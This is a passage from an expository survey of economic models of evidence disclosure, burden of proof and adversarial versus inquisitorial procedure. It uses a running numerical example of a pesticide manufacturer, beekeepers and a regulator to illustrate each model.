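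Costs change this, and an earlier result by the same economists explains why. In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) consider two people, Anne and Bob, who disagree and know it. Suppose Anne thinks the pesticide is 80 percent likely to be safe and Bob thinks it is 40 percent likely. A planned study has a 50 percent chance of settling the question and will otherwise find nothing. On average, Anne expects the study to leave her own belief unchanged but to move Bob's. She thinks that if it settles the question, there is an 80 percent chance it will prove the pesticide safe, so she expects Bob's belief to rise on average from 0.4 to 0.6. Bob likewise expects Anne's to fall on average from 0.8 to 0.6. Each expects new information to move the other towards his or her own view, and more informative evidence to move the other further. This holds for any study when there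 are only two possible truths, such as safe and harmful, but with more than two it requires some conditions on how the beliefs and the evidence line up.

A manufacturer who hides a result is in Anne's position, because he knows something the regulator does not. When disclosure is free, a manufacturer whose result is right at the threshold agrees with the regulator, because her belief after his silence is exactly what his result justifies. He therefore does not expect the beekeepers' evidence to move her in either direction. Once showing or hiding a result has a cost, her belief after his silence differs from what the threshold result justifies, and he starts to care about what else she will hear.

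### When it costs something to hide or to show evidence

Hiding evidence can be expensive if it comes to light later. In January 2015 the American road safety agency fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. Showing evidence can also be expensive. A company in a lawsuit has to pay lawyers to sort through its documents and black out parts of them, and a drinks company that discloses its ingredients may give its recipe to competitors. Kartik and colleagues consider the net cost, which is the larger of these two costs minus the smaller.

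To see what happens in each case, suppose the pesticide manufacturer has a result half the time, and the cost of hiding or showing it matters as much to him as a change of 0.1 in the regulator's belief. The study from Anne and Bob's disagreement, which settles the question half the time, replaces the beekeepers. Kartik and colleagues note that their reasoning applies to any independent source of information, whether or not an interested party supplies it.

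| | He hides results below (alone) | He hides results below (with the study) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding costs 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| No cost | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Showing costs 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.63 |

Suppose hiding a result costs a manufacturer 0.1. Without the study, a manufacturer with a result of 0.32 is indifferent between showing it and hiding it, because silence leads the regulator to believe 0.42, which leaves him with 0.32 after the cost. He knows that 0.42 is more optimistic than his evidence warrants, so if there is a study, he expects it to pull her belief down towards 0.32, to 0.37 on average. Hiding would then leave him with 0.27, so he prefers to show his result.

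When showing a result is costly, the study instead gives a manufacturer a reason to stay silent. If he is the only source of evidence and his result is 0.52, he is indifferent, because showing it leaves him with 0.42 after costs and silence also leaves the regulator's belief at 0.42. With the study, he prefers silence, because the regulator is more pessimistic than he is and he expects the study to raise her belief to 0.47 on average, at no cost to him.

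With two interested parties instead of a study, each one's disclosure affects the other's. If hiding evidence is costly, each party discloses more because the other does, and the regulator always gains from adding a party. If showing evidence is costly, each party discloses less the more the other discloses. A manufacturer, for example, discloses less because he expects the beekeepers' evidence, on average, to correct the regulator's excessive suspicion of his silence. This differs from ordinary free-riding, in which people leave the work to others who want the same thing, because the manufacturer doesn't want the beekeepers to succeed.

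When showing evidence is costly, whether a second party helps the regulator depends on the numbers. Kartik and colleagues construct a case in which adding one makes her worse off, even though the parties want opposite things. The pesticide is equally likely to be safe or harmful. Each side has evidence 80 percent of the time. When a side has evidence, it is conclusive 30 percent of the time and otherwise weak, justifying a belief of 0.7 or 0.3. Showing it costs 0.36. The regulator's loss is the square of the distance between her belief and the truth, which averages 0.25 if she learns nothing.

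With the manufacturer alone, silence leads the judge to a belief of about 0.31. Showing weak evidence in his favour earns him 0.7 minus 0.36, or 0.34, so he shows it, along with any conclusive evidence. Her average loss in this best case is 0.1864. When the beekeepers join in, silence earns him 0.3414 even under the assumptions least favourable to it, so he withholds his weak evidence. The beekeepers withhold theirs for the same reason. Both sides now show only conclusive evidence, and the judge's average loss rises to 0.19.

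The difference is only about 2 percent, and showing evidence is very expensive in this example, so it is better to treat the example as proof that harm is possible than as an estimate of how much harm to expect. If the cost of showing evidence rises further, to 0.38, there is an equilibrium in which the beekeepers give up entirely. The manufacturer then goes back to showing his weak evidence, and the regulator's loss returns to 0.1864. In this case, a reform that made evidence cheaper to present could leave her worse informed.

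Kartik and colleagues think this qualifies Shin's case for adversarial procedure, since evidence is often expensive to prepare for arbitration or a trial. Their results support adding parties where the law punishes suppressing evidence, as it does when American prosecutors fail to hand over evidence that helps the defence. The conclusions hold for any number of parties, and the main reasoning also holds when the parties speak in turn or when the regulator is unsure which side each one is on.

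### The same evidence in two hands

The assumption of independent evidence matters a great deal. In a lawsuit, the two sides often fight over the same letter or medical record. Suppose the manufacturer and the beekeepers each have a 50% chance of holding a copy of the same trial result, and neither knows whether the other has it. If both are silent, the regulator cannot tell whether the manufacturer is hiding a bad result or the beekeepers are hiding a good one. These suspicions cancel, so her estimate stays at 0.5. The manufacturer therefore hides any result below 0.5, although he would have shown any result above 0.41 if he were the only advocate.

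Kartik and colleagues prove that whenever two opposed parties may hold the same evidence and messages are free, each discloses less than he would alone. In the example, the regulator still does better with both parties, because the beekeepers have a copy as often as their opponent does and publish what he now hides. If the beekeepers rarely had a copy, the regulator could lose evidence that their opponent would have shown on his own, and some decision makers would then prefer to hear only one party. In Milgrom and Roberts's model, all the evidence comes out because both sides certainly have it, and much of the protection that a naive judge gets from opposed parties comes from that certainty.

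The results also depend on how each party's payoff varies with the judge's belief. When messages are free, a second party has no effect on what the first discloses, as long as the first always strictly prefers the judge's belief to be higher, or always lower. The results about costly messages are more sensitive to payoffs and can reverse when payoffs do not rise in proportion to the judge's belief. This limits how well the results apply to courts, because a claimant who wins if the judge thinks his case more likely than not gains nothing when her belief rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model have payoffs of this kind, since they are paid only when the decision goes their way.

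### Paying for evidence that one may hide

Somebody also had to pay for the trial, and Beniers and colleagues point out that suppression disappears in a model like theirs, because an advocate who has to work for evidence looks only for what he would want to show. That makes sense for someone searching an archive for proof of harm, but a field trial can turn out either way, so its sponsor may get a result he would rather not show.

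The freedom to hide that result may be the reason he ran the trial. *Investment in Concealable Information* (Xu and Suen, 2012) shows that a party who must reveal everything he finds has no incentive to look. If the manufacturer had to reveal every result, he would expect the trial to leave the regulator's belief at 0.5 on average, where it started. If he may hide bad results, he can gain from good ones while limiting the harm from bad ones, so the trial becomes worth paying for. And because the regulator expects him to search harder, she becomes more suspicious of his silence, which makes him more willing to show what he has. Greater freedom to hide evidence can therefore lead to more evidence being disclosed. This complicates the case for punishing suppression, because a penalty that gets existing evidence disclosed may also discourage people from gathering any.

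*Investment in concealable information by biased experts* finds that an expert in this situation invests less in evidence when other experts are present, whether they are on his side or against him. Suppose again that the regulator thinks the manufacturer has a result half the time, so that silence leaves her belief at 0.41. If he has not yet run a trial, running one raises her belief by about 0.17 on average, because a good result lifts it above 0.41. When we add the study that settles the question half the time, his own trial makes no difference in those cases, because the truth comes out whatever he does. The trial's value to him therefore falls by half, to less than 0.09. If it costs him the equivalent of 0.12, he will run it only if there is no other source.

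The effect appears even if the experts disclose as they would have done alone, and it can be strong enough that the regulator prefers one biased expert, who will be better informed, to two with opposite biases. This does not contradict Dewatripont and Tirole's case for two advocates, because their advocates are paid enough to keep working, whereas these experts receive nothing from the regulator and have less to gain when someone else may correct her. The result also depends on the experts' payoffs rising or falling in proportion to her belief. A regulator who relies on unpaid partisans may therefore get several superficial investigations if she invites more of them.

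### Choosing which test to run

A party can also influence the judge by choosing which test to run. The literature on this question, known as Bayesian persuasion, usually assumes that nobody has private information at first and that the judge sees which test each party ran and how it turned out. Under these assumptions, a party cannot hide a result by staying silent, but he can still choose a test that leaves the judge uncertain in a way that helps him.

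Suppose the regulator will license the pesticide only if she thinks it at least 80 percent likely to be safe. A decisive trial would get the manufacturer his licence half the time. He does better with a lenient trial that passes every safe pesticide and a quarter of the harmful ones. The pesticide then passes 62.5 percent of the time, and a pass makes it exactly 80 percent likely to be safe, so the regulator licenses it even though she knows the trial was lenient.

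The beekeepers can undo this by running a decisive test of their own, which brings the manufacturer's chance of a licence back down to 50 percent. Ravindran and Cui (2020), in *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games*, study parties whose interests are exactly opposed and who can choose independent tests, and find that for most such preferences the decision-maker learns the whole truth. Any remaining doubt gives one side a reason to test again. If the regulator's belief stops at 0.6, she refuses the licence, and the manufacturer would gain from another test. If it stops at 0.9, she grants the licence, and the beekeepers would gain from one. The exception is when the parties' payoffs move in exact proportion to her belief. Neither side expects any test to change that belief on average, so neither has a reason to run one. Kartik and colleagues assume payoffs of this kind, which partly explains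 why their conclusions about competition are much less favourable.

When interests are not exactly opposed, competition has no general tendency to reveal more. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) shows that the result depends on which tests each party can run. Whatever the parties want, competition never reveals less than collusion would if each party can always add information on its own to reach any more informative outcome that is feasible. Beekeepers who can retest the same samples that passed the manufacturer's trial are well placed to do this. If they can run only a separate trial in another valley, they may be unable to expose the manufacturer's lenient passes without also revealing something that hurts them, and may prefer not to run it.

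Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, assume that every sender can choose any test, including one whose errors are related to those of a rival's test, and find that more competition then tends to produce more information. Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, compared single and competing senders in a laboratory. Single senders tended to choose noisy tests, as the theory predicts, and the people deciding went along with them. Two competing senders, who chose their tests publicly and one after the other, revealed more information in total than one did.

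## The burden of proof and the weighing of one-sided evidence

When both sides are equally likely to hold a trial result and neither shows it, the regulator's suspicions of them cancel out. If one side is more likely to know the truth, silence counts against that side. Shin bases his case for the adversarial procedure on this difference. Even when neither side proves anything, the judge can learn from the contest if she puts the burden of proof on the side more likely to know the truth.

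### Ruling against the side that should have known

In a simplified version of the argument, the pesticide is either safe or harmful, with equal probability, and the regulator must license it or refuse. The manufacturer, which has a laboratory, learns the truth 80 percent of the time, and the beekeepers learn it 40 percent of the time. Anyone who knows the truth can prove it or keep quiet, so the manufacturer speaks only if it knows the pesticide is safe, and the beekeepers speak only if they know it is harmful.

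Of 100 such pesticides, 50 are safe and 50 are harmful. The manufacturer proves safety for 40 of the safe ones, and the beekeepers prove harm for 20 of the harmful ones. That leaves 10 safe and 30 harmful pesticides for which neither side presents proof. A pesticide without proof either way is therefore three times as likely to be harmful as safe, and the regulator should refuse the licence. She then errs only in refusing the 10 safe pesticides that the manufacturer could not prove safe, an error rate of 10 percent.

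Suppose she relies instead on a neutral investigator who learns the truth 60 percent of the time, the average of the two parties' rates, and always reports it. In the other 40 of every 100 cases, he has nothing to report, and she can't infer from that which way the truth lies. She has to guess, and she gets 20 of them wrong.

| Manufacturer knows | Beekeepers know | After silence | Error rate with the parties | Error rate with the investigator |
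|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Either decision | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 50% | Refuse | 15% | 20% |
| 80% | 40% | Refuse | 10% | 20% |
| 100% | 20% | Refuse | 0% | 20% |

The gap is always a quarter of the difference between the parties' chances of knowing, so it is zero when they are equally well informed. It is widest in the last row because a manufacturer who is certain to know the truth cannot hide it, by the same unravelling argument as before.

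Shin finds the adversarial procedure strictly superior, which is a stronger result than the tie in the first row. A 1996 version of his paper attributes this to increasing marginal returns, meaning that the better informed an interested party already is, the more the judge gains from a further improvement. Shin finds nothing similar for an arbitrator who investigates for himself. The reduced version shows the same pattern. If the beekeepers' chance of knowing rose from 40 to 80 percent, the regulator would make as many mistakes as before, because she already decides in their favour when nobody speaks. A further rise to 100 percent would eliminate her mistakes, once she had moved the burden of proof to them. By contrast, equal improvements in the investigator's knowledge always reduce mistakes by the same amount.

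Increasing returns make uneven knowledge between the parties useful, even if neither is better informed overall. Suppose the manufacturer is the party that knows the truth 80 percent of the time in half of all cases, and the beekeepers are in the other half. Each side then knows the truth 60 percent of the time overall, the same as the investigator. A regulator who can tell the two kinds of case apart will still be wrong only 10 percent of the time.

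The burden can also be a matter of degree. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) considers an arbitrator who must set an amount of compensation, and shows that the arbitrator can sometimes follow a simple rule that requires only a probability distribution over the possible facts. As an illustration, suppose the right amount is equally likely to be anything up to $100,000, and a single document shows the figure. The claimant has a copy 80 percent of the time and the defendant 40 percent. If neither produces it, the arbitrator should award about $36,600 instead of $50,000. Because the claimant would hide a document showing less than $36,600 and the defendant would hide one showing more, the arbitrator in effect treats each amount below that figure as three times as likely as each amount above it. The average squared error is a fifth lower than if the arbitrator had relied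 on an investigator who finds the document 60 percent of the time.

### How much the contest contributes

Shin's assumption that the arbitrator is as well informed as the parties *on average* matters a great deal. Between them, the manufacturer and the beekeepers know the truth in 88 percent of cases. If an investigator had access to everything either side knew, the regulator would be wrong only 6 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent under the adversarial procedure. The ranking of the two procedures therefore depends on whether a neutral investigator could ever get that access, which is doubtful.

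The reduced version doesn't need two advocates. The regulator could hear only the manufacturer, announce that she will refuse the licence unless it proves the pesticide safe, and still be wrong only 10 percent of the time. The gain here comes from placing the burden of proof on the better-informed party. An opponent matters more when the decision is an amount, as with the compensation, because the defendant's evidence then changes the award.

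The burden of proof also spreads mistakes unevenly. No harmful pesticide gets a licence, but one in five safe pesticides is refused. A regulator who thinks refusing a safe pesticide is more than three times as bad as licensing a harmful one should therefore reverse the burden, even though she will make more mistakes in total. She should also reverse it if she started out more than 75 percent sure that the pesticide was safe.

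All of this assumes she knows who is better informed. If she has no idea, she learns nothing from silence and her error rate returns to 20 percent. If she mistakenly thinks the beekeepers know more, she licenses the pesticide after silence and errs in 30 percent of cases. With these numbers, she gains from interpreting silence if she is right more than half the time about who knows more. That seems achievable when a company has a laboratory and its critics do not, but harder when two business partners disagree about what was said in a conversation. The argument also applies only to hard evidence, as Shin suspected and *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) confirms.

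### Presumptions that sustain themselves

In a lawsuit, the court usually already has some evidence, and a party's silence changes how the court should read it. Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, model a negligence claim, such as a patient's claim against a physician. Both sides have the basic records. Either may have further evidence, and the court cannot tell who does.

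In one numerical example, a basic record is 1.7 times as likely to arise after careless treatment as after careful treatment. If the two sides are equally likely to have more evidence, their reasons for hiding it cancel out, so the court can take the record at face value and the patient wins. If the patient has further evidence 80 percent of the time and the physician 60 percent, their silence lowers the ratio to about 0.95, and the patient loses. If those chances are reversed, the ratio rises to about 3 and the patient wins. The same record can therefore justify opposite verdicts, depending on which side was more likely to have further evidence.

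Demougin and Fluet judge these rules by how well they encourage physicians to take care, rather than by their accuracy. They therefore have the court start from even odds, whatever it knows about how often physicians are careless. They mention the old puzzle of a concert at which 600 of the 1,000 people in the audience did not pay. Someone picked at random is 60 percent likely to be a gate-crasher, and a court that only wanted to minimise mistakes would find against him. But that figure would be the same whether or not he had paid, so a verdict based on it gives nobody a reason to buy a ticket.

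A court can reason correctly and still put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Suppose further evidence is costly to present and the physician is more likely to have it, so he should bear the burden. If the court usually rules for physicians when the record is ambiguous, he has no reason to pay for evidence he doesn't need. His silence is then no evidence of whether he was careful, and the court is right not to hold it against him. In one of Demougin and Fluet's cases, the ratio after silence is 1.15 when the court expects physicians to defend themselves and 0.90 when it does not. Either presumption sustains itself, and a patient with only the basic record sues only if the court expects physicians to defend themselves. They find that this happens when both sides are likely to be well informed, which is also when silence is most informative.

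Legislatures and higher courts can fix the burden of proof for a whole class of cases, though a general rule will sometimes be wrong for an individual case. The judge can also announce halfway through how she will rule if she hears nothing more. German civil judges may do this, and they cannot easily depart from the announcement because the party they misled could appeal. In the model, a binding announcement makes the right burden the only equilibrium. The procedure remains adversarial by the definition used here because the parties still supply all the evidence, but the judge has to communicate with them during the case. Block and Parker, who compared passive and active referees in experiments, likewise interpret their results as suggesting that adversarial procedure needs guidelines on the burden of proof.

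### When the parties must first find out

Both of these models assume that the parties already have their information. If they have to search for it, the burden of proof affects who searches. A manufacturer who loses when nobody speaks has good reason to run trials, while the beekeepers have none because they win anyway. This does no harm as long as the burden is on the side that is better at searching. But if the regulator expects the beekeepers to search and licenses the pesticide when nobody speaks, the manufacturer has no reason to search. The regulator's expectations then turn out to be correct, and she errs in 30 percent of cases. She would have done better with the investigator, provided he could be motivated to search.

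Kim (2014), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition*, compares how accurate decisions are when advocates must acquire the information and when the judge must acquire it herself. There are only two possible decisions. The advocates exert more effort than the inquisitorial judge, and the adversarial judge also learns from what they fail to disclose, as in Shin's model. But the adversarial procedure has a communication problem, which can be bad enough to make the inquisitorial procedure more accurate despite its weak incentives.

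In the pesticide example, if the manufacturer bears the burden of proof, knowing the truth ten percentage points more often raises his chance of winning by five points. The same improvement raises a regulator's chance of deciding correctly by five points if she investigates for herself. He will therefore search harder than she does if winning is worth more to him than being right is to her, as it usually is for a company with a product at stake. But much of what the parties find never reaches her. If each side knows the truth 60 percent of the time, at least one of them knows it in 84 percent of cases, yet she sees proof in only 60 percent because the side that the truth would hurt keeps quiet. She errs in 20 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent if she had everything they found. An inquisitorial judge can therefore search much less than two advocates combined and still decide as accurately.

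### Jurors who take a selection for a sample

Shin's judge knows exactly how much to infer from a party's silence. By contrast, the juror in Froeb and Kobayashi's *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* (1996) treats the evidence the parties choose to show as a random sample of all the evidence, and is also biased from the start. She still reaches the decision she would have made with full information, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

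A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose three quarters of all possible field tests would favour the manufacturer. Each test costs either side 1, and each side's gain rises in proportion to the juror's belief in its favour, up to 64. The manufacturer needs one and a third tests on average to get a favourable result, while the beekeepers need four to get an unfavourable one. Each side keeps adding results until the next one costs more than it is worth. In equilibrium the manufacturer presents nine favourable results and the beekeepers present three unfavourable ones. The juror takes these for a random sample of twelve and correctly concludes that 75 percent of tests favour the manufacturer. She is right even though each side showed her only the results that helped it, because favourable results are more common and therefore cheaper to find.

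The two sides offset a juror's bias in the same way, but only while both are still spending. If the juror dislikes pesticide companies and starts out as if she had already seen two unfavourable results, the beekeepers save money by presenting one result instead of three, and her conclusion is still 75 percent. If her bias is worth six unfavourable results, the beekeepers present nothing, and the manufacturer presents eleven and then stops, leaving her belief at about 65 percent.

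*Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian* concludes that criticisms of juries for bias or for crude rules of thumb may be overstated. This seems a fair reply to anyone who thinks a naive juror must reach a bad verdict, but applying it to real trials requires strong assumptions. In the paper's example, both sides face the same cost per test and have equal amounts at stake. Otherwise, the juror's answer would lean towards the side with cheaper evidence or more at stake.

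### The midpoint between two extremes

Kobayashi and Froeb model the adversarial procedure as one where each side shows only its most favorable piece of evidence and the judge takes the midpoint. They compare this estimate with the average of a neutral sample, which represents the inquisitorial procedure. Which estimate is better depends partly on how the evidence is distributed.

Suppose one partisan shows a judge the highest of ten independent measurements of the same quantity, and the other shows the lowest. If the errors follow a uniform distribution, meaning that all errors within some limit are equally likely and none exceed it, the midpoint between the two has only 45 percent of the variance of the average of all ten. The judge then gets a better estimate from the partisans than from an honest investigator who reports the average. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell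 curve), the midpoint has 1.86 times the variance of the average.

If measurements are uniformly distributed around the truth, the truth lies exactly halfway between the distribution's two edges. Ten measurements will probably include one close to each edge, so the eight in the middle add little except noise. A bell curve has no edges, and its most extreme measurements are the most erratic, so a judge who looks only at those discards the reliable measurements.

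The contrast is sharper with more evidence. With a hundred measurements, the variance of the midpoint is about 6 percent of the average's if errors are uniform, but roughly nine times the average's if they are normal. This matters for the argument that the parties are better informed than any investigator, because with normal errors, two advocates choosing from a hundred measurements give the judge an estimate only slightly more precise than an investigator's average of ten.

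If the evidence is lopsided, the midpoint is wrong on average as well as imprecise. Suppose most hives lose few bees and a few lose a great many, following an exponential distribution. The midpoint will on average be about 50 percent too high with ten hives and about 160 percent too high with a hundred. The error grows because the beekeepers find worse hives as the search goes on, while losses in the manufacturer's best hive can't fall below zero. A judge who knew the shape of the distribution could correct for this, but she would need to learn it from a source other than the parties.

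### Choosing between interpretations

The parties may also agree on the evidence but disagree about what it means. In an antitrust trial over a merger, for instance, each side hires an economist to build a model that predicts prices, and a tribunal that could not build one itself has to choose between the two. Froeb, Ganglmair and Tschantz (2016), in *Adversarial Decision-Making*, treat this as a contest in which each side proposes an interpretation and the court tries to pick the one that better fits the evidence.

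If the court can always tell which interpretation fits better, both sides propose the best one, because any exaggeration would lose to a slightly smaller one. A court that sometimes gets the comparison wrong gives each side a reason to exaggerate, since a bolder claim wins less often but gains that side more when it succeeds. In one version, an interpretation that fits twice as well as its rival wins two thirds of the time. A more discerning court might choose it four times in five.

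The two sides' exaggerations do not necessarily cancel out. If the evidence strongly rules out very low damages but only weakly rules out very high ones, the plaintiff can move further from the best estimate than the defendant can before losing credibility. Froeb and colleagues find that the resulting bias favours the side with the more extreme and less likely interpretation. This bias disappears as the evidence grows or the court becomes more discerning. How discerning people can be is uncertain, but the paper quotes the statistician Irving Good's view that the smallest change people can ordinarily notice is a shift from even odds to about five to four.

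### Dividing attention between the advocates

A judge who cannot make advocates disclose everything can still decide how much space each of them gets. In a model first posted in August 2026, Cao and Sun ask how she should divide that space. As in their example with the nines and fours, she averages what she sees, and the space assigned to a withheld result stays empty.

A new result raises the regulator's average if it is above that average and lowers it if it is below. The manufacturer therefore shows every result above the regulator's eventual estimate, and the beekeepers show every result below it. Together, the results they show produce that estimate, and Cao and Sun prove that only one estimate is possible for any given set of results. For large pools drawn from the same distribution, equal space always makes the estimate correct, as it did in the example.

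Unequal space has a curious effect. Suppose both sides' results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the true average is 0.5:

| Manufacturer's share of the space | Regulator's estimate | Share of his results he shows | Average of those results | Share of their results the beekeepers show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.75 | 50% |
| 80% | 0.67 | 33% | 0.83 | 67% |
| 99% | 0.91 | 9% | 0.95 | 91% |

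As the manufacturer gets more space, he shows a smaller share of the results he has, yet the estimate moves in his favor. Someone who checked fairness by counting how often each side's results appeared could easily miss this. The last row is more encouraging, because giving the beekeepers a hundredth of the space lowers the estimate to 0.91, whereas with no opposition it would approach 1.

Equal space is wrong when the two sides' evidence differs in kind. If the manufacturer's results are spread twice as widely around the truth as the beekeepers', his favourable results are on average twice as far from it, and he should get a third of the space instead of half. The regulator has to set the shares before she knows the truth, and the right shares may depend on it. In one of Cao and Sun's examples, the true value is 4 or 6, and the advocate arguing for a higher value should get 31 percent of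 the space if it is 4 and 69 percent if it is 6. If 6 has a probability of 80 percent, she does best by giving him 61 percent, which reduces her expected squared error by about a third compared with equal shares.

How much the regulator learns depends mostly on the rule about empty space. If an advocate may transfer the space from a withheld result to a better one, he will fill all his space with his single most favourable result. With equal shares, the regulator is again left with the midpoint between two extremes. Cao and Sun assume that the lowest and highest possible results are the same whatever the truth is, so in large pools she learns nothing from that midpoint. In the example with uniform errors, the midpoint did well because both edges moved with the truth. Ordinary hearings look more like the version with transfers, since each side gets an hour and uses it for its best points.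 To get the benefits of fixed space, an institution would have to register every study in advance, authenticate the results, and refuse substitutes.

Even with the right shares, the regulator's estimate is less precise than if both sides had disclosed everything. In the uniform example with equal space and equal pools, its variance is 25 percent higher.

Cao and Sun cite experiments in which people are less suspicious of missing evidence than they should be, but the experiments don't show that people ignore it completely. Cao and Sun's main effect still holds if the regulator fills each blank with some neutral value, as long as she gives that value less weight than a result she can see. The effect may not hold if she works out why the space is blank, as Shin's arbitrator would. Her belief would then depend on what each advocate left out as well as what he showed, and he might no longer do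 best by showing everything on his side of her estimate.

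## When advocates can distort the evidence

So far we have assumed that advocates could hide a trial result but not change it. Real advocates can also distort what the result shows. A manufacturer can pick a statistical model that makes dead bees look like ordinary winter losses, and a beekeeper can find an expert who counts every weak hive as poisoned. The greater the distortion, the more experts charge and the harder it is to produce convincing documents. Economists call this expense and effort the falsification cost, and usually assume that it rises with the distance between the report and the truth.

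The models differ in how much it costs to falsify evidence. They range from models of hard evidence, which costs so much to falsify that nobody tries, to models of mere talk, which costs nothing to falsify. Most real testimony is somewhere in between.

### Two experts whose talk is free

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A model of expertise*, ask whether a decision maker should consult a second expert when she has only claims that experts can make freely, whether or not they are true. Both experts know the truth, and both want to pull the decision away from what is best for her. One expert alone withholds much of what he knows. Adding a second can help her only if the two lean in opposite directions. Even then, she never learns the whole truth if each speaks only once.

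Marco Battaglini showed in 2002 that the regulator can do better when her decision has several dimensions. Suppose she has to set the dose of a pesticide and the spraying season. The manufacturer wants a higher dose than she does but agrees with her about the season, and the beekeepers want a shorter season but agree with her about the dose. She can ask the manufacturer about the season and the beekeepers about the dose, and believe both.

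Hearing both sides does not help the decision-maker when they want opposite answers to a single question and lose nothing by misreporting. If the manufacturer always wants a lower number and the beekeepers always want a higher one, each side has the same options and aims whatever the truth is. Because one side gains what the other loses, the average result is also the same whatever the truth is. Her decision therefore cannot depend on the truth, and she would do as well without listening. She can learn from such advocates only if they lose something by misreporting.

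### Testimony at the judge's request

*Accuracy versus Falsification Costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2007) studies an arbiter who can summon one party, both or neither. In the pesticide case, suppose the regulator must decide how much the manufacturer owes the beekeepers for lost bees. Before hearing anyone, she expects the loss to be $100,000, with a standard deviation of $20,000. Both sides know the true figure. Preparing a submission costs $500 even if it is honest. The falsification cost grows with the square of the distortion, so misreporting by $10,000 costs $5,000, while misreporting by $20,000 costs $20,000.

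Suppose the regulator summons only the beekeepers. If every extra dollar they claim raises the award by a dollar, they will exaggerate until the last dollar of exaggeration costs them a dollar, which happens at $10,000. She knows this, subtracts $10,000 from their claim, and awards the right amount. They gain nothing from exaggerating, but they can't stop, because she would take $10,000 off an honest claim too. In this equilibrium they exaggerate as much as they would if she believed every word. The manufacturer doesn't overpay, but the beekeepers still spend $5,000 on distortion.

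Now suppose she summons both sides. The beekeepers claim too much, the manufacturer admits too little, and she takes the midpoint. A dollar of exaggeration now moves the award by only 50 cents, so each side stops at $5,000 of distortion, which costs it $1,250. Together they spend $2,500 on distortion, half of what the beekeepers spent alone. Even with two submissions to prepare, the total is $3,500, compared with $5,500 for one side.

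Suppose a submission costs γ plus κ times the square of the distortion. A party who testifies alone then distorts by 1/(2κ), and each of two parties distorts by 1/(4κ). Hearing both is cheaper when γ is below 1/(8κ), or $2,500 in the example. With hard evidence, the second submission would be wasted because the first already proves the amount. Emons and Fluet present their result as qualifying the economist Gordon Tullock's old complaint that adversarial systems pay for misleading evidence twice.

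In equilibrium, the two reports are always $10,000 apart. The result depends on how the regulator interprets any other gap. If the reports are further apart, she assumes that only one side has departed from the usual exaggeration and that either side is equally likely to have done so. She therefore gives each report half the weight. This assumption is reasonable when the two sides have equal resources and reputations, but less so when one is a multinational and the other a village association.

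If misreporting becomes cheaper, the parties spend more on it. Suppose any given distortion costs a quarter as much as before. The beekeepers, testifying alone, would then exaggerate by $40,000 instead of $10,000 and spend $20,000 on it instead of $5,000. The award would still be right. In this model, testimony stays informative as long as misreporting isn't free. But if misreporting gets cheap enough, the parties spend so much on it that the regulator does better to hear nobody and award $100,000.

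Emons and Fluet suggest two ways of reducing the waste. She can announce that she may not read the submissions. If she reads them half the time, an exaggeration pays off half as often, and the parties exaggerate half as much. The price is a less accurate award whenever she leaves them unread. (They mention Italian judges who are too overloaded to read everything, although it seems unlikely that anyone planned this as a way to discourage lying.)

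The other way is to hear the parties in turn. If the manufacturer speaks first and understates the loss, the beekeepers can reply by exaggerating it, and the regulator then works out the truth from the beekeepers' report and ignores the manufacturer's. The manufacturer therefore gains nothing by understating, so in one equilibrium both sides tell the truth and the regulator pays only for the two submissions. But it is still an equilibrium for both sides to distort by $5,000, and Emons and Fluet admit that it is unclear why the parties would settle on the honest one.

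### Testimony the parties volunteer

*Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony*, a later paper by Emons and Fluet (2011), compares letting the parties decide whether to testify, which it calls the adversarial procedure, with having the judge summon them, which it calls inquisitorial. The parties supply all the evidence under both procedures, so the comparison is really between a passive judge and an active one.

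When testimony is voluntary, at most one side testifies. If the beekeepers testify, the regulator infers the true loss, so the manufacturer would spend $500 on a submission that changed nothing. If the true loss is within $500 of the $100,000 the regulator already expected, neither side testifies, because neither could gain enough to cover the cost of a submission. Outside that range, the side that gains from the regulator learning the true loss testifies. The width of the range depends only on the cost of a submission, not on how easy it is to misreport.

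Volunteers also exaggerate less than a party who has to testify alone. When the beekeepers come forward, the regulator knows that their loss is at least $100,500, so if they lost exactly that much, they can say so and she will believe them. Their exaggeration grows from zero as the loss gets further from what she expected, approaching $10,000 for extreme losses. She can't infer a minimum loss when she has summoned the party herself, so that party must exaggerate even a modest claim.

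The formulas give these costs for the pesticide, with "cheap" meaning a quarter of the original falsification cost:

| | Misreporting is costly | Misreporting is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion by one side summoned alone | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Distortion by each side summoned together | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Total cost if she summons one side | $5,500 | $20,500 |
| Total cost if she summons both | $3,500 | $11,000 |
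| Average total cost if they volunteer | $4,000 | $7,800 |

The procedures are almost equally accurate, so the comparison is almost entirely about waste. A summons always leads to the right award, while voluntary testimony leads to an error of at most $500 in about 2 percent of cases.

When misreporting is costly, summoning both sides is cheaper and slightly more accurate than waiting for volunteers. If accuracy is worth less than $3,500 to the decision-maker, she can refuse to hear anyone, which she cannot do when the parties decide who is heard. Choosing whom to hear is therefore better for her however much she values accuracy. When misreporting is cheap, relying on volunteers is better across a wide range of values she might place on accuracy. She would prefer to choose only if accuracy were worth less than about $7,800 to her, in which case she would hear nobody, or if it mattered so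 much that even a rare error of a few hundred dollars outweighed the $3,200 saved by relying on volunteers.

The result reverses because it depends on how far the truth usually lies from her expectations, compared with how much a lone party would distort. When misreporting is costly, the standard deviation of $20,000 is twice the full distortion of $10,000, so most losses are extreme enough to make volunteers exaggerate almost fully, and confronting two parties halves the waste. When misreporting costs little, the full distortion is $40,000, and few losses lie far enough from $100,000 for volunteers to exaggerate by nearly that much.

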